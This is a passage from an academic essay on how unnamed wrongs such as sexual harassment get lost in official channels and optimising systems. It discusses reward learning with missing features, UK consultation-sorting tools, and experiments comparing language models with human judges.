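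O'Brien and Li call this "rightful resistance". It depends on divisions within the state, because leaders in Beijing have their own reasons to want to know when local officials disobey them. Unlike the hidden transcripts that Scott described, the villagers' protest was public and noisy, and its loyal language gave them some protection. Officials could not easily punish people for quoting the Party's promises, though some beat and arrested them anyway.

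The villagers sometimes got fees reduced, elections rerun or cadres removed. O'Brien and Li worked largely from interviews and accounts of particular conflicts, which can't show how often the method succeeds. The method works only against breaches of a rule. A villager could use the 5% cap against a township that exceeded it, but the cap didn't help someone who thought 5% was itself unjust, or whose grievance no central document mentioned. After higher authorities disappointed them, some villagers confronted local officials directly, so using the official vocabulary did not permanently limit them to it.

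Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) describes a campaign for "comparable worth", a concept that did badly in court. It means that an employer should pay the same for different jobs of equal value. Campaigners used job evaluations, which score jobs on such things as skill, effort and responsibility. These often showed that employers paid less for jobs that women mostly did than for men's jobs with the same score. A law that required equal pay for equal work was little use to a secretary whose employer paid every secretary the same low wage.

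In *County of Washington v. Gunther* (1981), the Supreme Court let female jail guards sue over their pay even though their jobs were not equal to the male guards' jobs, but it avoided endorsing comparable worth. In 1983, a federal judge found that Washington State had discriminated by underpaying employees in mostly female jobs. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1985, holding that the state could pay market rates. The union and the state then settled, raising the workers' pay.

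McCann argues that the lawsuits helped even where the workers lost, because they brought publicity, gave unions a way to recruit women and made employers more willing to negotiate. Activists told him that the campaign had changed what they thought they were entitled to. This evidence comes largely from participants, who had reason to value what they had done. Strong public-sector unions might have won some of the raises without going to court, and employers had less reason to fear a lawsuit once judges had turned against the idea. Most of the gains were in government jobs, where voters could put pressure on the employer. Still, the campaign shows that a concept can change people's pay without entering the official vocabulary.

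### When the official version takes over

The Washington State workers could lose in court and keep their demand because a union was also pressing it in its own terms. The women at General Motors had less support outside the court. Wangelin had wanted them to join the other race case, whose plaintiffs won part of their claim, but Crenshaw notes that the court never considered the seniority rule in that case. If the judges had merged the two suits, the official record might have shown a partial victory for Black workers and omitted the women's complaint about the layoffs.

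Putting a grievance into official terms seems to advance it when the complainants keep describing it in their own words outside the channel and the available remedy addresses what they object to. A villager who wants an illegal fee refunded loses little by quoting the rule against it. The official version replaces the original complaint when no other version survives, or when the remedy meets a different demand, as when people who want a safer product receive money. This risk is greatest for people who complain alone, because they have nobody to remind them or the institution what they first asked for. These conclusions rest on a few cases, and researchers are more likely to hear of complaints that somebody organised around.

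A grievance can also regain what it lost when it was put into official terms. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman in Chicago whom the police strip-searched during a routine traffic stop. She sued the police department and won damages, but the lawsuit turned a grievance about how the police treated women into one person's claim for money. After she told her story on television, hundreds of women called the station to say that something similar had happened to them.

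## What an optimising system cannot register

The judges who rejected harassment claims in 1975 had at least heard what happened, but an optimising system picks whichever option scores highest on its objective, using only the quantities its designers chose to record. A complaint that changes none of those quantities cannot affect which option it picks.

Let *s* be a situation, such as a particular job, and let *f(s)* be the list of features, or recorded quantities, that describes it. The system turns this list into a score, *U(f(s))*, and ranks situations by their scores. If two situations *s* and *t* have the same list, so that *f(s) = f(t)*, then *U(f(s)) = U(f(t))* for any formula *U*, and the system must rank them equally. A complaint that rests only on a difference between *s* and *t* that the list omits cannot change the ranking, even if everyone who reads the complaint believes it.

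### Two jobs with the same score

A public employment service might use such a system to place unemployed people in work. The system scores each job as weekly pay, minus 2 for every hour worked, minus 0.5 for every minute of travel. Two jobs each pay 400 for 38 hours, with 30 minutes of travel, but in one of them the supervisor gropes staff. Both jobs score 400 − 76 − 15 = 309.

The four kinds of complaint that people make about official decisions bear on different parts of this calculation.

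| Complaint | Part of the model in dispute | Effect if the service agrees |
|---|---|---|
| "The journey takes 50 minutes, not 30" | A value in *f(s)* | That job falls to 299 |
| "You deducted 3 for each hour instead of 2" | The application of *U* | The job rises from 271 to 309 |
| "Travel should cost 1 a minute" | The weights in *U* | Both jobs fall to 294 |
| "The supervisor gropes us" | The list of features itself | Both jobs stay at 309 |

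Even if a reformer got every change she wanted to the weights, the two jobs would still tie, whether she doubled the deduction for travel or abolished it.

Real systems may record thousands of features, and two jobs would then hardly ever match exactly. The difficulty remains, because the groping would still affect the ranking only if it changed something the system records. The system might rank one job higher because its premises are newer, for example.

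A wrong that nobody has named will often still leave a trace. Suppose the service's managers notice that people keep leaving certain jobs, and they deduct from each job's score 200 times the chance that the worker will quit. In the safe job that chance is 10%, so the score falls by 20, to 289. Under the groping supervisor it is 40%, so the score falls by 80, to 229. The system now steers people towards the safe job, which is an improvement, and nobody had to name the wrong.

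But the system has recorded the wrong as staff turnover, and it can reduce turnover without reducing groping. The chance of quitting depends on who takes the job. A woman with savings may leave within weeks, while a woman with debts and two children may put up with a great deal. If the system sends only people who cannot afford to quit, the chance falls to 10% and the score returns to 289. An employer could get the same result by paying 60 more a week, and a government could get it by refusing benefits to anyone who resigned, as New York did to Carmita Wood.

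A careful designer could close some of these routes, for instance by estimating how often a worker with ample savings would quit each job. But she would need some reason to question the turnover figures. If she already suspected that workers were resigning because of mistreatment, she would do better to record the mistreatment.

### Coming to consider something new

Decision theorists say an agent undergoes "awareness growth" when it starts to consider a possibility or distinction that it had not represented. The placement system would undergo it if "a job at 400, 38 hours and 30 minutes" split into two descriptions, one with a groping supervisor and one without.

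Standard models of knowledge can hardly represent this. As Rathke (2024) explains in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, such a model starts with a set of states, each a way the world might be, and specifies which states the agent can tell apart. The agent knows a claim if it is true in every state she cannot rule out. She may be uncertain about many things, but the modeller has already listed them all.

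In 1998, the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that the problem goes deeper than an incomplete list. Suppose that Ann has never thought of sexual harassment, and let X stand for "Ann is unaware of sexual harassment". Their proof uses three assumptions, all of which look reasonable:

- Ann can never know X, because to know it she would have to be thinking about sexual harassment.
- If X is true, Ann is also unaware of X.
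- If Ann is unaware of something, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

The first assumption implies that "Ann does not know X" is true in every state. Agents in a standard model know whatever is true in every state, so Ann knows that she does not know X. But the other two assumptions imply that if she is unaware of sexual harassment, she does not know that she does not know X. This is a contradiction, so Ann cannot be unaware of anything within the model.

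Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, dispute the usual conclusion that standard models cannot represent unawareness at all. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models can handle two of them. The theorem is also about models of knowledge, and it does not show that a machine could never acquire a new concept. But it suggests that designers can't represent what a system has overlooked simply by making it uncertain about the possibilities it already considers.

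Another branch of the theory concerns what an agent should believe after becoming aware of a new possibility. In 2013, the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule they called "reverse Bayesianism". The agent adds the new possibility but keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the condition as π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F), where π₀ and π₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after, and E and F are any two events it could already describe.

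For example, suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a woman resigned because of a better offer and a 40% chance that she resigned because of her journey to work. The official then learns that harassment can drive people out of jobs. If he gives this new explanation 20%, the rule requires him to lower the others to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. If he gives it 50%, they fall to 30% and 20%. The rule allows both, so it does not settle how probable the new explanation is.

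The philosopher Anna Mahtani objects that the rule can give conflicting instructions. In one of her examples, a visitor is staying in a flat that Bob rents from a live-in landlord, and hears someone singing in the shower. The visitor thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, and therefore equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord. Then she realises there might be a second tenant. She cannot keep both "Bob" and "a tenant" as likely as the landlord unless she gives the second tenant no chance of being the singer. A benefits official who had always taken "personal reasons" to mean family or health would have the same trouble on first hearing of harassment, because he would have to decide whether to keep the odds he gave to "personal reasons" or the odds he gave to "family or health".

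Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Someone who sees his partner slip into his best friend's house may suspect an affair. If he then realises that they could be planning him a surprise party, an affair should seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Similarly, an official who had put a firm's many resignations down to unreliable staff should trust that explanation less, relative to long journeys, once she has thought of harassment. A defender of the rule can answer that the official both becomes aware of a new possibility and learns something. *Unforeseen Evidence* separates the two in roughly this way and treats the learning as a second step, an ordinary update on evidence. This saves the rule, but the rule then applies in full only when becoming aware of a possibility carries no information,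 and hearing a complaint usually carries some.

According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), the 2013 theory also left out an agent's awareness that it may be missing something, which Karni and Vierø added in 2017. An agent with this awareness can assign some probability to an outcome it has not thought of. Similarly, the "other" box on a form indicates that the list is incomplete, but not what is missing.

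All these rules are about belief. Even an official who was certain that the supervisor groped his staff would have to decide how much to deduct from the job's score, and neither the old weights nor the probabilities supply a figure. A deduction of zero would record the groping without affecting the score. A deduction of 50 would be smaller than the 60 the job had already lost because of the groping's effect on turnover, and an employer could cancel it by paying 50 more a week. Many people would say that no amount of pay should cancel it, and that the service should refuse to send anyone there. If they are right, the new concept belongs outside the sum, as a limit on which jobs the system may offer. A weighted sum allows enough extra pay to offset any drawback, so the choice between a weight and a limit is itself a moral question.

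### Translating an old objective

Some researchers have tried to translate an existing objective automatically into a new description of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or "ontology", and who then replaces that model. For example, an agent that has to keep a room warm may define warmth by the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

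De Blanc proposes finding a function φ that translates each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then scoring the new state by the old objective, *U(φ(s))*. His program picks the translation that lets each model predict the other's behaviour as well as possible. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers that there are five. The program matched the old right-hand end to the new one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions, so the agent still headed for the right-hand end.

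De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and suitable only for certain small models. It also has the same limit as the placement system, this time in how it translates new states into old ones. If two new states s and t translate into the same old state, so that φ(s) = φ(t), they get the same score. A placement system that had learned to tell safe jobs from harassing ones would translate both back to "400, 38 hours, 30 minutes" and score both at 309. If harassment also made people quit, the translation would probably match the harassing job with an old state of high turnover. This suits a method meant to preserve a goal through a change in physics, but someone complaining that the goal left something out wants the goal to change.

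### Noticing that a feature is missing

Something has to prompt a system to look for a new feature. Robotics researchers have studied what that prompt might be, because people often want things from a household robot that its designers never listed. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues considered a robot arm that carries a cup and ranks its possible paths by a weighted sum of features. A person can correct the arm by pushing it. Suppose a woman pushes it away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The standard learning rule adjusts the weight of whatever known feature the push changed. If her push also moved the cup slightly closer to the table, the robot will carry it lower from then on, though she never asked for that.

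Bobu and colleagues compare the person's actual push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the known features. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push straight down. A push that goes mostly sideways takes much more effort than that purpose required, so the person probably wanted something else. They calculate

β = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²),

where ‖u‖² measures the effort of the actual push, ‖u\*‖² measures the effort of the easiest one, and *k* is 7 for an arm with seven joints. If the actual effort was 10 and the easiest push would have taken 9.5, β is 7, and the known features explain the push well. If the easiest push would have taken only 3, β is 0.5. When β is low, the robot changes its weights very little.

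When people in a 12-person trial corrected something this robot had no feature for, it stayed significantly closer to the path they wanted than a robot that learned from every push. When it had the feature, the two robots did about equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with this robot, but rated the two about equally on whether they completed the task properly. This is to be expected, because the test stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one.

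The test can also miss a gap. For *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from people. Some of the paths also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred, with high confidence, that the person cared about avoiding the laptop. Similarly, if the groping supervisor's workplace were also the furthest away, the placement system could attribute every refusal to the length of the journey. Bobu and colleagues add that a robot with more features can more easily explain a correction wrongly.

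In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues went further and had the robot ask for the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold, the person gives the robot several "feature traces" by moving its arm from a position where the thing she cares about is strongly present to one where it is absent, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. A small neural network learns a function that falls steadily along every trace. The robot adds this function to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push it could not explain to adjust the weight. Twelve users, each giving ten traces per feature in a simulator, taught features that came much closer to the researchers' intended ones than to random guesses.

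This method is attractive for people with a grievance they cannot name, because they can give a trace without naming what it shows. A worker who could not say what was wrong might still be able to rank five workplaces from worst to best. But Bobu and colleagues told their users which feature to teach, and did not test whether people could teach something they knew only implicitly. They also thought people might not know how to demonstrate anything as abstract as comfort.

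The neural network could learn only from what the robot already sensed, namely the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and the angle of its hand. The new feature is a function of that raw record, so it has the same value for any two situations with identical records, and the system still cannot distinguish them. An employment service that records only a workplace's pay, hours and travel could not extract a measure of harassment from its files, however many traces people gave it.

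The robot also gets its new weight from one person's push. That is reasonable in her own kitchen, but in a government the change would affect everyone, and people would disagree about how hard to push.

### A missing feature or an irrational person

The 2018 test used a model of human behaviour in which people usually choose options that score well. The model's "rationality coefficient", β, measures how reliably they do so. At a high β, they almost always choose the best option, and at zero they choose at random. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the person is acting carelessly, and β alone cannot distinguish the two.

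This could go wrong in a placement system that learned from people's choices. Suppose it offers 100 women a choice between the job with the groping supervisor, which scores 309 on the original formula, and a safe job with the same hours and travel that pays 370 and so scores 279. Many of the women have heard about the supervisor, and 80 take the safe job. If β can't fall below zero, the model can never give the lower-scoring job a probability above one half. The best fit is then β = 0, so according to the model the women chose at random, even though random choice would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce a split of 80 to 20.

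A designer could instead fix β and let the system adjust its weights. Pay is the only recorded difference between the two jobs, so the system would infer that these women prefer to earn less. It might then offer them worse-paid work.

Mistakes tend to scatter, whereas people who share a reason tend to depart from the system's predictions in the same direction, so a designer can look for misfits that lean one way. Bobu and colleagues expect that, with enough varied input, no single setting of the known weights will explain everything people do. Finding the pattern depends on the system keeping the misfits and comparing them. If it assesses each refusal separately and discards those with a low β, it will lose the 80 refusals without detecting what they have in common.

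How designers make the system respond to a low β matters as much as the estimate. The 2018 robot largely ignored the push, while the later one asked the person to teach it something. An official who receives a baffling complaint has much the same choice.

More recent work has concentrated on asking people better questions, mostly about features that the designers have already listed. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a person's physical correction with an explanation in ordinary language, but uses both to set weights on known features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look at how much each feature varies when people demonstrate a task. If someone keeps a cup upright every time but carries it past a laptop at varying distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too focused on the cup to think about it. Her demonstrations cannot show which, so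 the robot tells her that it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more. Complaints that never mention a problem are ambiguous in the same way, and asking people directly is a sensible response, but the robot can ask only about features on its list.

A language model helps to decide which features on that list are relevant to the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu use its judgement to keep the weights of seemingly irrelevant features close to zero. The robot then shows a person two possible movements and asks which she prefers, telling her to concentrate on the features it is unsure about. In simulation, starting the robot with these judgements improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. But when the robot gives this instruction, it treats her answers as evidence about only those features, so if the language model has wrongly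 dismissed a feature, no answer she gives will restore it. If the two movements are the same on the features in question, her answer carries no information. Under such a model, a worker's strong preference for one of the two jobs at 309 would be no more informative than a random choice.

Other researchers are still trying to extend the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that revises the features themselves in response to corrections given in words. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes one that lets people rearrange objects around the robot to show what they mean, and warns that a learner can fit a correction perfectly while learning the wrong feature. All this research concerns robots that do physical tasks for a person who is nearby, can see the mistake and wants the robot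 to do better. None of it tests a system that thousands of strangers depend on, some of whom may have reason to mislead it.

### Trying to measure the gap

An auditor might hope to find missing concepts from outside a system by measuring how well it serves people as knowers. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) proposes measuring epistemic injustice as a deficit, Δ = |I\* − I|, the gap between an ideal condition I\* and the actual one, I. When listeners disbelieve a speaker out of prejudice, I\* is her reliability and I is the credibility they give her. For hermeneutical injustice, I\* is the stock of shared concepts and I is the part of it that she can use.

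Quaresmini and colleagues borrow measures of inequality from economics to summarise how such goods are spread across a population. One of these, the Hoover index, gives the share of the total that would have to change hands to make everyone equal. If three people can each use eight concepts and a fourth can use none, six of the 24 would have to move, and the index is 0.25. Quaresmini and colleagues prefer to use several indices together, and their simulation of a social network supports this. The network had 100 members in two equal groups, and the platform periodically amplified some members' influence. Amplifying a random half of the members made attention more unequal overall than amplifying one group did, but amplifying one group separated the groups far more. An auditor using only one of these measures could have misjudged which policy was more harmful.

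These measures could expose much that ordinary fairness tests miss. For example, a tribunal might decide men's and women's cases with equal accuracy while giving women's testimony less credence. The framework also covers contributory injustice, where a group has a concept that those in power refuse to use. An auditor could in principle count the concepts a group has put forward and check how many the institution has adopted, but she would first have to learn them from the group.

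But the formula for hermeneutical injustice gives the wrong answer when nobody has the concept. It compares the concepts a person can use with those her society already shares, and a concept that does not yet exist is missing from both. If Carmita Wood could use every concept that other Americans shared in early 1974, her deficit was zero. The Hoover index would also be zero, because everyone lacked the concept of sexual harassment equally, including the men who had no need of it. Fricker's original definition covers this case because it concerns a gap in the shared concepts themselves. If the activists' new term had spread among women before officials learned it, the measured inequality would have risen while the women's position was improving.

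Quaresmini and colleagues do not claim to capture everything that makes these injustices wrong, and they call the choice of what to measure a central challenge. An auditor could try to repair the formula by setting I\* to include the concepts that people need but nobody has, though she would then have to know what those concepts were.

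## Whether language models that read free text remove the limit

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce words. It can read a complaint in ordinary prose, so an office that uses one may not need a form with boxes. This seems to solve the problem of an optimising system that ignores any feature its designers did not list. The complaint becomes part of the record, so two jobs with otherwise identical entries now differ if a worker at one has written that the supervisor gropes her.

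Someone who cannot say which category is missing can describe what happened and let a language model classify it. The model can also read every response, whereas people who analyse public consultations usually draw up their list of themes from a sample. Britain's Department for Transport advises its staff to read 100 to 200 responses for this purpose, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). A wrong that affects one respondent in a thousand would probably not turn up in such a sample. The model could in principle find all the respondents who share it, and the lone teenager with Kaposi's sarcoma whom Star imagined might learn of the others.

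### After the complaint arrives

Whether this happens depends on what the office does with the text. Suppose New York's unemployment office had used such a system in 1974, and Carmita Wood had written freely about the professor's advances, her illness and Cornell's refusal to transfer her. The outputs below are invented, but each fairly describes her case in the terms of the time.

| Step | Possible output | What drops out |
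|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Resigned after difficulties with a supervisor that affected her health" | The sexual advances |
| Sorting into themes | "Workplace stress" | Any link to other women who described advances |
| Matching to a rule | "Left voluntarily: was there good cause?" | Anything the rule does not count as good cause |
| Decision | "Claim refused" | The reasons she gave |

Each step replaces a text with something shorter. A later step that receives only the label must treat all complaints with that label alike, as with the placement system's two tied jobs. An office can avoid this by passing on the original text with the label, provided that someone or something reads it again. The rule requiring "good cause" is harder to avoid. Even a perfect reader would have to decide whether Wood had good cause, and the state had already ruled that harassment did not qualify.

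### Sorting public responses in Britain

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, asking people to comment on proposals, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Its use shows what happens when officials sort comments that people write in their own words with a language model, although a consultation differs from a complaint channel because the government owes no respondent an individual answer.

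The science and technology department, DSIT, published a description of Consult in May 2025. The software first adds background to the consultation question, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then draws up topics from batches of responses, merges similar ones, rewords any that imply a stance so that they sound neutral, and assigns topics to each response. Officials can edit the results. DSIT says there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions.

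Several of these steps could remove a new moral concept. A person who thinks the government has asked the wrong question may neither agree nor disagree with the proposal. Neutral wording is useful because it lets a topic such as "freedom of choice" cover people on both sides, but it can also remove the judgment that something is wrong, which is part of a new moral concept. For example, a neutral version of "sexual harassment" might be "relations between supervisors and staff".

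Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had given each response and corrected them where they disagreed. They changed nothing in 60% of responses. The average F1 score, a common measure of agreement, was 0.76 out of 1. It combines precision, *P*, which is the share of Consult's themes that the official accepted, with recall, *R*, which is the share of the official's themes that Consult had found:

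F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If an official chooses themes A and C and Consult found only A, then *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Consult and the officials could also use two other labels: "Other", for a reason that was not on the list, and "No Reason Given". Consult used "Other" 47 times and the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where an official added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Consult had apparently recorded these people as giving no reason when the official thought they had given one that wasn't on the list. Some of the 793 were probably not new reasons, since the officials said they sometimes used "Other" for negative responses or because they had overlooked an existing theme.

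Makinson and colleagues concluded that Consult struggled to identify missing themes. But when the officials reviewed the responses they had marked "Other", they often felt that Consult's first, longer list of themes had covered them. Many of those themes disappeared when Consult condensed the list and the officials revised it. The officials said afterwards that they should have trusted the original themes more.

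In a larger test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of responses, whereas two people reviewing the same response agreed fully on its themes only 65% of the time. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.816 and 0.710. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

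This comparison favours the tool because every reviewer started from Consult's suggestions. Two people who edit the same draft usually end up further from each other than either is from the draft. If two reviewers each independently left 73% of responses unchanged, both would leave the same response unchanged only about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). They could reach 65% agreement only by making some identical changes. When the transport ministry tested its own tool, F1 was 0.75 where people had sorted the responses without seeing the software's output, and 0.93 where they had corrected that output. The two tests used different responses, but the ministry accepts that reviewers may lean towards the first answer they see.

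In the benefits test, Consult had no label for responses that fitted no theme. The reviewers could mark these "None of the above", and did so for 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in the main round, or about 3,200. They used the label almost equally often for people who reported a disability and people who did not, so the list of themes does not seem to have neglected disabled people in particular. The Incubator took the low figure as reassurance that no common theme was missing, which is reasonable for officials who want to know what most people think. But a new moral concept starts out uncommon. When the Incubator compared rankings of themes, it left out any that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. Average F1 scores are also insensitive to rare concerns. A tool that sorted 980 responses perfectly and failed completely on 20 that described an unnamed wrong would score 0.98.

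Agreement was much lower on responses that came through a campaign website, whose questions included how losing a disability benefit would affect people's lives. Two reviewers' F1 score with each other was about 0.48, and Consult's scores with reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42. A later round with one reviewer per response gave 0.86, possibly because the themes were clearer by then. Personal accounts resemble complaints more closely than comments on a proposal do, and the early scores suggest that they can be hard for both people and software to sort.

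The transport ministry's tool does more to preserve rare views. Besides the main themes, it looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people mention but that may matter for policy. In live trials on 198,000 responses, staff ended up with 749 golden insights and 480 main themes. Without human help, the tool found 124 of the 165 main themes that analysts had found, or 75%. Half the themes it proposed matched none of the analysts' themes. Some of these were probably mistakes and others may have been real concerns that the analysts had missed, but the ministry did not separate the two.

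Officials may then remove themes they consider unimportant for policy. To assign the remaining themes, the tool runs several models and records a theme only if most of them identify it in the response. This makes the results more reliable, but it discards an unusual reading that only one model detects. So software of this kind could bring a rare wrong to an official's attention, but the official would still decide whether it stayed on the list.

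These tools are cheap enough to spread. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says Consult is still on trial with a small number of live consultations, with a wider launch planned for 2027. The housing ministry has supported a similar pilot for comments on local development plans (MHCLG, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*, 2026). Officials in all these cases are supposed to read some responses themselves, and much depends on whether they keep doing so as they come to trust the software.

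### Models as judges

A complaint also needs a decision, and researchers have begun to compare language models with human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). It had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

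Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to act more like a human judge, but none worked.

Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case, a passenger is hurt in an accident while getting a lift from a friend, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. As Lawtee explains in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the answer in advance, whereas a standard, such as "reasonable care", calls for judgement. GPT-5 gave the legally correct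 answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often when it was a rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This helps with most complaints about facts and rules. A driver with a sound case against a parking fine would want a decision-maker who is right every time. Posner was less enthusiastic in a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, where he said that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, without the motives and pressures behind real decisions. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, quotes the first paper's claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

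In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments with short fictional cases, covering about 50,000 decisions in all. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the law against what seemed fair in the particular case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people.

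If the models respond this way to complaints, whoever writes the instructions will decide in advance whether an argument from justice can count. An official can do this for thousands of cases with one sentence that complainants may never see. The Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) describes a related argument by Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen against using models to find the "ordinary meaning" of a law. They argue that this replaces a judge's own decision about what the law is with a prediction of what many people would say, and so curtails human discretion.

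These experiments bear only indirectly on new moral concepts, because feeling sympathy for a defendant differs from recognising a new kind of wrong. Judge Richey upheld Diane Williams's harassment claim by extending earlier cases, and a formalist could have done the same. But Katz and Zamir also found that the models' answers varied far less than people's. This could matter a great deal, because if one model had decided all six of the early harassment cases, the women might have all won or all lost. Because judges disagreed, Williams won at a time when most of them thought she had no claim.

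### Evidence that models grasp more than the wording

Other results are more encouraging. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked whether models can apply a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and someone who brings a naughty pet monkey does the reverse. People consider both wording and purpose when they judge whether someone broke the rule.

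Models might do this only because they have read the published experiments. To test this, Nunes and colleagues' first study used matching cases written after the models' training had ended. They gave either the old or the new cases to 115 people and to 240 separate runs of each of four models. The models' judgements closely tracked the people's on both sets. People relied slightly less on the wording in the new cases, which the researchers had not expected, and every model shifted the same way. The models seem to have responded to a difference between the two sets that the researchers had not intended.

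This is hard to reconcile with the rigid models that Katz and Zamir describe. One possible explanation is that a rule's purpose is part of the rule, while sympathy or fairness is a reason from outside it. A model might therefore handle an argument like Richey's, which stayed within the statute, but give no weight to the Ithaca activists' broader objection to treating women workers as sexual objects. Most of the models in the judging experiments also date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may differ. Nunes and colleagues found in a later study that Claude Sonnet 5 gave purpose more weight when it spent more effort on reasoning.

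Many legal standards ask what is "reasonable". In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many inappropriate comments a co-worker should make before someone reports it. About half of the people gave the ideal amount instead. The models' answers generally fell within the range of people's answers, but they were more uniform and more favourable to government and corporations. They also matched the views of white, male, older and more educated respondents more closely than those of others. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more systematic research. If they hold up, the people who most need a new concept would have their complaints judged by a model whose answers about what is reasonable are closest to those of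 the people who need it least.

A complainant with an unfamiliar argument also needs a decision-maker that can be persuaded. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge should be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the more skilful advocate. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. To measure how much the quality of the advocate changed the result, they had models of differing ability write arguments for both sides and other models decide the cases. Earlier work they cite found that larger models were harder to persuade, and that models in general were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. A complaint about an unnamed wrong would usually be subjective, which might help the complainant but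 would equally help an employer with a better advocate.

### A test with an unnamed wrong

None of these experiments includes a complaint that rests on a concept missing from both the law and the model's training text. Nunes and colleagues wrote new cases, but about familiar rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors and no shooting of wild animals. The question about inappropriate comments only works if everyone already knows what an inappropriate comment is. Giving Wood's story to a current model wouldn't test this either, because the model's training text includes fifty years of writing about sexual harassment.

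Researchers could instead invent an imaginary town with unfamiliar institutions and a practice that harms people through a combination of acts that each look harmless alone. They would write 1,000 complaints to the town's office, 20 of them from victims of this practice. Each victim would describe part of it in different words, without having a name for it. Another 20 complaints would share a tone but no common cause, to check whether the software finds patterns that don't exist.

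The researchers would have the model summarize all 1,000 complaints, sort them into themes, match them to the town's rules and decide them. After each step they would count how many of the 20 still contained the facts that set them apart, and note whether the model had grouped them together. Then they would repeat the test twice, once with a complaint that names and defines the wrong, and once with an earlier ruling that a judge could extend to cover it. If the model groups the complaints only when someone supplies the name, the obstacle is the missing concept. If it groups them and still rejects them all, the obstacle is the rule or the way the model applies it.

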